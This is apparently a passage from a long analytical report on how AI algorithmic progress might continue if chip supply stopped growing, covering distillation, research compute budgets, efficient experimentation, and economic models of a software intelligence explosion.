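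In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, and far more on a narrow test. He doubts that the overall reduction is tenfold, partly because developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning. IFP estimates that distillation makes up for about 6.5 months of the predicted 13-month lag. At 12× a year, that is a factor of 3.8, which would explain the whole advantage without any contribution from scarcity. But IFP had little data and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

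Chinese companies also copy methods. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. According to ChinaTalk, a follower can buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply a few months later. These are ordinary ways to catch up, and followers can use them whether or not they are short of chips.

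### Did scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some of DeepSeek's work was clearly a response to restricted hardware. A company with faster links would have had less reason to write DualPipe or to limit each token to four servers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that chip scarcity probably prompted many of the innovations that Chinese developers have published. Developers with little compute may also take more risks because, as Ho notes, a failed gamble on a new method wastes less compute when training runs are small.

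A workaround for slow links helps restricted developers catch up but doesn't necessarily put them ahead. V3 was no faster per chip than Llama. Ho thinks that companies with more compute are, if anything, likely to find new methods faster, because they can run more experiments, pay researchers more and test methods that work only at large scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. American companies can also use Chinese innovations, such as multi-head latent attention, when developers publish them.

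DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, while the leading American companies publish very little, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had found the same efficiency improvements earlier. If they had, DeepSeek's papers would show that efficient research is possible with scarce chips, but not that the scarcity caused the efficiency.

The evidence that more chips would have helped is stronger. Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad and increase their training compute when they can, which they would be unlikely to do if scarcity helped them. Ho concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out. He also thinks their lag has stayed fairly constant because the difference in compute has.

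The experiment is therefore better evidence about a follower with fewer chips than about a whole field whose chip supply has stopped growing. DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier while increasing its pre-training compute only 2.3× a year, but it could learn from leading developers throughout.

Recent changes may help separate these explanations. ByteDance's founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, so its progress could be compared with that of rivals that still distil. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the defences. If distillation explains most of the advantage, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year. But new limits on rented chips arrived at about the same time and should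 also widen the lag.

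## Research records on getting more from each experiment

AI developers use more compute to work out how to train a model than to train the one they release. If their chip supply stopped growing, they could gain a lot by running experiments more efficiently, but experiments that use less compute can also lead them to choose the wrong methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it.

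### How much compute goes to experiments

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Only around $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive model. Epoch AI estimated its cost from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, the cost would be

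100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

Even that is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs probably took a minority of the compute.

MiniMax and Zhipu, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. A single video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share of spending on final runs falls to about 12%.

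In the newest figures, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, up from about 52% a year earlier. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

| Developer | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute |
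| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 22.6% |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 95% | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Unknown |

For MiniMax and Zhipu, the first column comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which covers only part of 2025. The second column covers periods that start in late 2024.

These figures are shares of spending, and computation is probably split less unevenly. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If final runs take 10% of spending and use 35% of their chips' peak speed, while everything else uses 15%, then final runs perform about 21% of the operations.

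If a developer with a fixed stock of chips uses 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and 10% for its final training run, learning to get the same information from half as much experimental compute would free 45% of the total. The final run could then be 5.5 times as large, with no loss of research. Stopping experiments altogether would allow a final run ten times as large, but only once, and the developer would have no new methods for the run after that.

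### Small runs as stand-ins for large ones

A budget of 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, is enough for ten experiments of 10^24 FLOP or a thousand of 10^22. Most laboratories mix the sizes. They train small proxy models with each candidate method, fit a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate it to the size of the planned run.

Predicting a large model's performance from smaller training runs can take very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 took 6.6×10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute for the 405B model. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes predicting the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

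Laboratories can also test in stages and drop the weakest ideas at each one. With 10^25 FLOP, a laboratory could spend a quarter of its budget on each of four stages:

| Compute per run | Ideas tested | Total compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2,500 | 2.5×10^24 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 250 | 2.5×10^24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 25 | 2.5×10^24 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 or 3 | 2.5×10^24 |

This plan screens 2,500 ideas and still tests the best few at 10^24 FLOP. It works only if the ranking at one size roughly predicts the ranking at the next. Suppose a new method is slightly worse than the old one at 10^22 FLOP but improves with scale, so that its compute-equivalent gain is

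g = 0.9 × (C / 10^22)^0.05

At 10^25 FLOP the gain is 0.9 × 1,000^0.05, or about 1.27. A laboratory that tested the method only at 10^22 FLOP, where the gain is 0.9, would reject a method equivalent to 27% more compute at 10^25 FLOP. If the exponent were −0.05 and the gain at 10^22 FLOP were 1.2, the laboratory would accept a method that is 15% worse than the old one at 10^25 FLOP.

Testing at two sizes should reveal the trend, and the smaller test uses little compute, but the laboratory may have to repeat each test several times because random variation between runs can easily hide the trend. In the first example, the gain rises from 0.80 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.90 at 10^22, a difference of 12%. With the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, a 12% difference in compute changes the removable part of the error by only about 1%.

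Stopping weak runs early saves compute within each stage. If a laboratory starts 100 equal runs and stops the worst 50 a quarter of the way through, it uses 62.5% of the compute needed to finish all 100. In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the first half of a run predicted the second half, which suggests that stopping early is often safe. It is riskier when the learning rate changes during the run. A high learning rate can make a model look worse for most of its training, until the rate drops near the end and the error falls quickly.

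### Settings that carry over to larger models

Before each run, researchers choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust. Bad settings can make a good method look useless. The best values usually change as a model grows, so researchers can't simply copy them from a small model to a large one, and searching for them again at full size takes a lot of compute.

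Greg Yang and colleagues found a way around this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Each number that a layer produces is a sum of n products, where n is the layer's width. The Adam optimizer changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. Those changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step moves it by about n × η. In a wider model the same learning rate therefore causes larger jumps. To keep the jumps the same size, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. A researcher who finds that 0.008 works best at a width of 256 would use

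0.008 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.0005

at a width of 4,096. The input and output layers follow different rules, and the starting values of the parameters also need rescaling. With all of these adjustments, the best settings for a narrow model stay close to the best for a wide one.

Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pre-training. Trying ten settings at full size would have taken about 140 times as much compute as the tuning did. But few developers would run that full-size search. They would guess the settings from earlier models and accept a slightly worse result, so the method probably gives them a better model more often than it saves them a lot of compute.

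The method doesn't reliably transfer settings that prevent overfitting, and its theory covers changes in width better than changes in depth or length of training. Some researchers instead find the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fit a trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did for their Transformers and LSTMs.

Even careful researchers can mistake poor tuning for a poor method. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer, when it processed more than 128 examples at a time. But they cite later work in which SGD came close to Adam with the right settings. A laboratory that cuts its tuning budget to save chips will make more of these mistakes.

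### The compute behind 36 published methods

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much compute it took to develop the methods in current models. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier Llama and DeepSeek models. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips (for scale, an H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second).

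| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Chips, in trillions of operations a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (splits a model's training data structures among chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6×10^19 | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1×10^23 | Not given |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 | 2,540 |
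| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9×10^21 | 2,200 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6×10^23 | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9×10^23 | Not given |

Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check the result. But some of the nine briefly needed very large clusters. Testing one method of dividing a model among chips took hardware equivalent to almost 500 H100s.

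Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about the same share under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

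The recent entries are less encouraging. Counting the catalogue's entries under different caps gives

| Cap on total FLOP | All 36 innovations | The 8 from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 3 |
| 4×10^23 | 36 | 8 |

A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed half of the whole catalogue but none of the methods from 2024. That half includes nine innovations with negligible FLOP, and without them the cap would have allowed only 9 of 27. Many of the negligible-FLOP innovations help spread training over more chips, which is less useful to a developer whose clusters have stopped growing.

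Among innovations that needed significant compute, FLOP per innovation rose 2.53× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.86× to 3.38×. Hardware speed rose 2.14× a year. Computing per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress.

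Barnett's figures describe how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Someone with a large cluster has little reason to look for the smallest convincing experiment. He expects that researchers under a compute cap would run smaller tests, stop them sooner and turn to ideas that take less compute to develop.

### Why research costs so much more than its published successes

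All 36 innovations together took about 1.5×10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and about 4% of that of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's research budget was on a completely different scale. If it spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs in 2024, at $2 per H100-hour and 15% of peak speed, that bought roughly

(4.5×10^9 / 2) × 3,600 × (0.15 × 10^15) ≈ 1.2×10^27 FLOP

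or 800 times as much as the whole catalogue. The price and the utilization are both guesses, but no reasonable choice would close the gap.

Much of the difference must come from work that Barnett's method leaves out. He didn't count failed experiments, later tests that confirmed an idea at larger scale, post-training, or the private research of closed companies. He also counted each paper without the earlier research it built on. His totals are therefore a lower bound on what researchers spent, and probably a very low one. Some of OpenAI's budget also went to things that aren't experiments, such as synthetic data.

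Predicting which experiments will fail is a promising way to save compute, because a laboratory could then skip most of them. Developers behind the frontier already do this to some extent, since they can see what worked for the leaders. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

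Research budgets have grown quickly over this period, so nobody has seen how a leading laboratory would economize. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If a laboratory's budget stayed at 1.2×10^27 FLOP a year and testing each idea took 10^24 FLOP, it could test 1,200 ideas a year. If the compute per idea kept growing 2.53× a year, after five years the laboratory could test only about a dozen ideas a year.

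That decline is probably steeper than a real freeze would cause. Tests keep getting larger partly because final runs do. A laboratory planning a run of 10^27 FLOP needs more evidence than one planning a run of 10^25, because it has to extend its scaling curves further. If final runs stopped growing, a test large enough one year would still be large enough the next, and each completed flagship model would add a full-scale data point to the curve. The compute needed per idea could still rise if the remaining improvements were smaller and harder to detect.

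### Ideas that small runs misjudge

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor tokenizer change. Barnett suggests that future work compare the resources each innovation required with its compute-equivalent gain. A rough version of this comparison is possible using the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which attributes most of the progress up to 2023 to two scale-dependent changes.

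The more important of the two, the Transformer, took only 4×10^19 FLOP to develop and could have been developed under every cap in the table. Its gain over the LSTM was already 7.9× in tiny models, so researchers could notice it without a large cluster, and it was about 77× at the compute levels of 2017.

Chinchilla's balance of model size and data was much easier to miss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it saves only about 20% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP, and DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to establish it. Small runs had also helped cause the original error. Later studies found that Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of its parameter counts, though they make up a large part of a small model and very little of a large one. The team had also used a fixed-length warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning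 rate gradually rises, which took up too much of the shortest runs. These choices would have mattered little in large models, but together they distorted the trend that the team extrapolated from small models to large ones.

People who train frontier models also report the opposite mistake. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. This mistake does less harm than rejecting a good idea if the laboratory catches it in a medium-sized run, because a good idea that fails its first small test may never get another.

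Some ideas also work only on capable models. Epoch AI cites reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of them with models that small, but needed larger ones to find out that the ideas were valuable.

A company with enough chips to train at 10^26 FLOP can still test its best ideas at 10^24 or 10^25, where reasoning training already works, even if it never gets more chips. It can't discover methods that help only at 10^28. It couldn't use those methods on its own chips anyway, but they might have been the next major source of progress if chip supply had kept growing.

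### Getting more work from each chip

A chip rarely runs at its rated speed. Model FLOP utilization is the share of that speed that goes into operations the model needs:

utilization = FLOP the model needs / (chips × time × peak FLOP per second)

Google reported 46% utilization for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. Such figures usually cover only the hours when training runs smoothly. Dividing the 3.8×10^25 FLOP Meta reported for its run by the run's total chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

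DeepSeek-V3 ran at about the same speed per chip. Its utilization was 35% when measured against the chips' 16-bit peak and 17% against their 8-bit peak. The 17% figure is closer to how much of the chips' capacity DeepSeek used, because it did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. The 35% figure is better for comparing it with Meta.

Other kinds of work use chips less fully. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and gave two lower ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%. They relied on assumptions because developers rarely report utilization for anything but their main pre-training runs.

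The largest remaining gains may therefore be in research experiments rather than final runs. If experiments take 90% of the R&D budget at 15% utilization, raising utilization to 30% doubles the number of experiments. Raising the final run's utilization from 40% to 50% makes only the remaining 10% of the budget 1.25 times as productive. Better scheduling and fewer failed jobs can raise utilization without new chips or new ideas about learning.

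AI has started to help with this work. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the models build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip, by 23%, which cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%.

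The difference between 23% and 1% arises because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. If it takes a fraction f of the total, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 f

so a 1% saving implies that f was about 5%. To cut the total by much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many kernels, or the few that take up most of the time. It also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5%. AI systems made similarly small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun in 2026.

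At Google's size, 0.7% is many chips, but it is tiny compared with an efficiency gain of 3× a year. At that rate, efficiency improves by 0.7% in a little over two days. Savings like these would have to come very often to make up for a halt in chip supply, and each one leaves less idle capacity for the next to recover. AlphaEvolve's main advantage for a developer short of chips may be that its tests take little compute. Timing a kernel takes seconds and its output is either right or wrong, whereas a new training method may need a run of 10^24 FLOP to show whether it works.

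## Economic models of research with a fixed stock of chips

AI research depends mainly on the work of researchers and the compute for their experiments. If the stock of chips stops growing, so does the compute for experiments, but research work could still increase a lot because AI systems have started to do some of it. Economists have modelled how much faster algorithms would then improve, and their results range from hardly any speedup to runaway acceleration. The results depend largely on how easily research work can replace experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and nobody has measured either well.

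### Labour, compute and the pace of research

A production function is a formula for how much a set of inputs produces. A simple one for AI research is

pace = L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is experiment compute, both relative to today's level. The pace is the rate at which efficiency improves. Ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would now triple about every three and a half months, at least until good ideas became scarcer. Ten times the compute with the same labour multiplies the pace by 2.8, and ten times both multiplies it by 10.

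The exponents are only illustrative. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that researchers working four times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 1.75×. If all of that speedup came from better algorithms, the exponent on labour would be 0.4.

At the other extreme, labour and compute are strict complements:

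pace = min(L, K)

Each researcher then needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful, and ten times the labour on the same chips brings no gain.

If AI did all the research, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. With exponents of 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for experiments, the best division is 55% of the chips for the researchers and 45% for the experiments. Developers seem to be moving in that direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

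### The elasticity of substitution

Most real cases should lie between these two formulas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The general formula is

pace = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

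and γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the formula with exponents, and as σ approaches 0, it becomes the formula for strict complements. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on the pace of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling with equal weights on labour and compute. The same formula also gives the pace for smaller increases in labour:

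| Elasticity σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |

Whether σ is 0.71 or 1 makes little difference to the speed of research when labour increases tenfold. If labour is unlimited, however, research can go at most 6 times as fast when σ is 0.71, but has no speed limit when σ is 1. Data from companies that have grown in the ordinary way will therefore be of little use for predicting what millions of AI researchers could do.

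### Returns to research

The other important quantity is r, the returns to research: the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for whole economies. With A for efficiency and F for research effort (the output of the production function), the yearly growth rate of efficiency is

growth of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

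θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more progress results from more effort at one time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the increase in F^λ must have just offset the increase in A^β, so

r = λ / β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of F)

If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1.

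If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability. In the simplest models, research effort therefore doubles too, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the extra researchers don't fully offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress slows.

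For example, let λ be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000×, take just under three years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency before the end of the fourth year. The formula leaves out physical limits, which real progress would reach first. If r is exactly 1, ten doublings take five years. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take more than twelve years. Progress slows but doesn't stop.

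### Published estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, and the one for language models was the highest. But the uncertainty ranges were wide and included values below 1.

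They also tried a more direct measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending after the release of ChatGPT. In continuous yearly rates, compute grew by 1.3 (about 3.7× a year), staff by 0.85 (2.3×) and efficiency by 1.1 (3×). They guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort because it takes about that share of research spending. Then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

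which is as close to the threshold as one could get with such rough inputs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Keeping that growth in effort and changing only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives a wide range:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
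| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute of 2023 | 2.1× | 0.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.1 |

The last column is rough because these estimates cover different periods, in which effort probably grew at different rates. Still, it shows that all the uncertainty about algorithmic progress carries over to r, and that a fairly small correction can move r across the threshold. In Davidson's constant-compute comparison, which used invented numbers, removing the effect of larger training runs lowered the yearly gain from 3.3× to 2.5×. That would lower r from 1.1 to 0.8.

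Research effort is also hard to measure. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, which came largely from computer vision. Figures for one company leave out what it learned from academics. Ho and Whitfill think academic labour and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than company effort, and the true r is higher than an estimate based on company data.

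### When only labour can grow

The threshold of 1 applies if total research effort grows as fast as efficiency does. On a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms supply more AI researchers but perhaps not more experiments. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, a doubling of labour raises research effort by only 0.55 of a doubling, and progress accelerates only if

0.55 × r > 1

so r has to be above 1.8. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, r has to be above 3. That puts all their central estimates well short of what is needed.

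Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for every elasticity. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace experiment compute, and r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as methods improve. They consider this implausible because even a fixed human workforce would then produce an explosion.

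In a note for Forethought, Davidson disputes the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to 1.

Suppose a laboratory has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments. If a useful test model takes 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory can run 1,000 tests. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same model takes 5×10^23 FLOP and the laboratory can run 2,000. But if a useful test has to be close in size to the laboratory's flagship run of, say, 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory can run only ten. Better algorithms don't change that number, because the flagship run uses the same compute to produce a better model, and a useful test still has to be close to that run in size.

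| What happens to experiments on fixed chips | Condition for accelerating progress |
| --- | --- |
| Their number rises with efficiency | r above 1 |
| Their number is fixed, but labour can replace them (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Their number is fixed, and labour has an exponent of 0.55 (σ = 1) | r above 1.8 |
| Their number is fixed, and σ is below 1 | Ideas become easier to find |

### What AI companies' purchases suggest

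Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024: headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible should choose its inputs so that

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

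If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 buys six times as much compute per employee, while a company with an elasticity of 0 buys the same amount per employee as before.

They estimated σ as 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. Then they assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, and replaced compute with the number of such experiments the company could run with it. The estimate dropped to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements.

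The same purchases can support opposite conclusions. Over a few years, the price of a FLOP halves, wages stay the same, and a hypothetical company buys ten times as much compute per researcher. This tenfold response to a twofold change in relative prices suggests that the company readily substitutes compute for researchers. But if its flagship training run also became ten times as large, each researcher can run only as many flagship-size experiments as before. Each of those experiments now costs five times as much, and the company hasn't cut back on them, which suggests that it can't do without them.

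The disagreement is therefore about whether research on larger models needs proportionally larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They point out that the data on raw compute are somewhat better, but also that adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the companies don't report. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of flagship-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near 0 badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year, in which final runs took only a tenth of research and development compute.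 The wages are partly guesses from job postings, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

The higher estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. The study describes its results as qualitatively similar across all its checks, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, unlike 2.58. The study has 27 observations from four companies, so it is best read as showing how much the answer depends on the role of large experiments.

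### The case for a sharp speedup

In work for Forethought, Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make the main argument that progress could speed up sharply without new chips. They call the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, the better algorithms supply more and better AI researchers, and the cycle speeds up. Davidson thinks the returns to research are comfortably high enough for this if compute doesn't impose a hard limit.

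Sceptics had used elasticities estimated for other parts of the economy. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Davidson finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers couldn't make progress ten times as fast by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early, testing ideas on smaller models and optimizing every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save on machinery.

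He also doubts that the manufacturing figures can support so strong a conclusion. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the explosion would multiply AI labour by many thousands. They usually measure effects within a year or so, before a company has reorganized its work around its more abundant input. And they measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times.

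His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would noticeably slow the explosion only in its later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. At a growth rate of 3× a year, the same increase would take more than ten years.

The most important objection is that experiments near flagship size can't be replaced. Davidson replies that laboratories may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of flagship-size experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against strict complements, but weaker evidence against a ceiling at some higher pace. Research staff grew quickly in the same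 years, which could have made up for part of the loss. The leading companies also took a larger share of the world's chips, so their capacity for large experiments may have fallen far less than the world's.

### Does better AI raise research effort enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists, avoids choosing a production function. It asks how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort, and combines this with two other quantities:

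r × (increase in research effort per unit of capability) × (increase in capability from better algorithms) > 1

When the product is above 1, progress accelerates with no growth in human labour or compute. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

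For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by 2026. Even if the earlier model had been no help at all, that comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes labour rather than all of research. With Redwood Research's estimate that labour four times as fast would speed up progress by 1.75×, the increase is only 3.6% per point.

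The threshold is much less certain than these figures make it look, because it assumes an r of 1. If efficiency grows 10× a year and effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But if the recent surge in coding inference means research effort is growing much faster than 3× a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The effect of each point also seems to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

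Acceleration could also begin and then fade if AI improves only some parts of the research process. Suppose training requires two operations that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that operation came to need no compute, training would still take half as much as before, so the gain would end at 2×. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts. They seem most likely in work that a program can check with little compute, such as speeding up inference, and less likely in the design of new architectures.

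*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a related limit, which applies while AI can do only part of the research. Better AI then lets each chip do more research work and reduces the number of tasks that still need a person. Because the tasks are complements, the ones that only people can do limit overall research output until AI can do them too. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its results don't cover that bottleneck.

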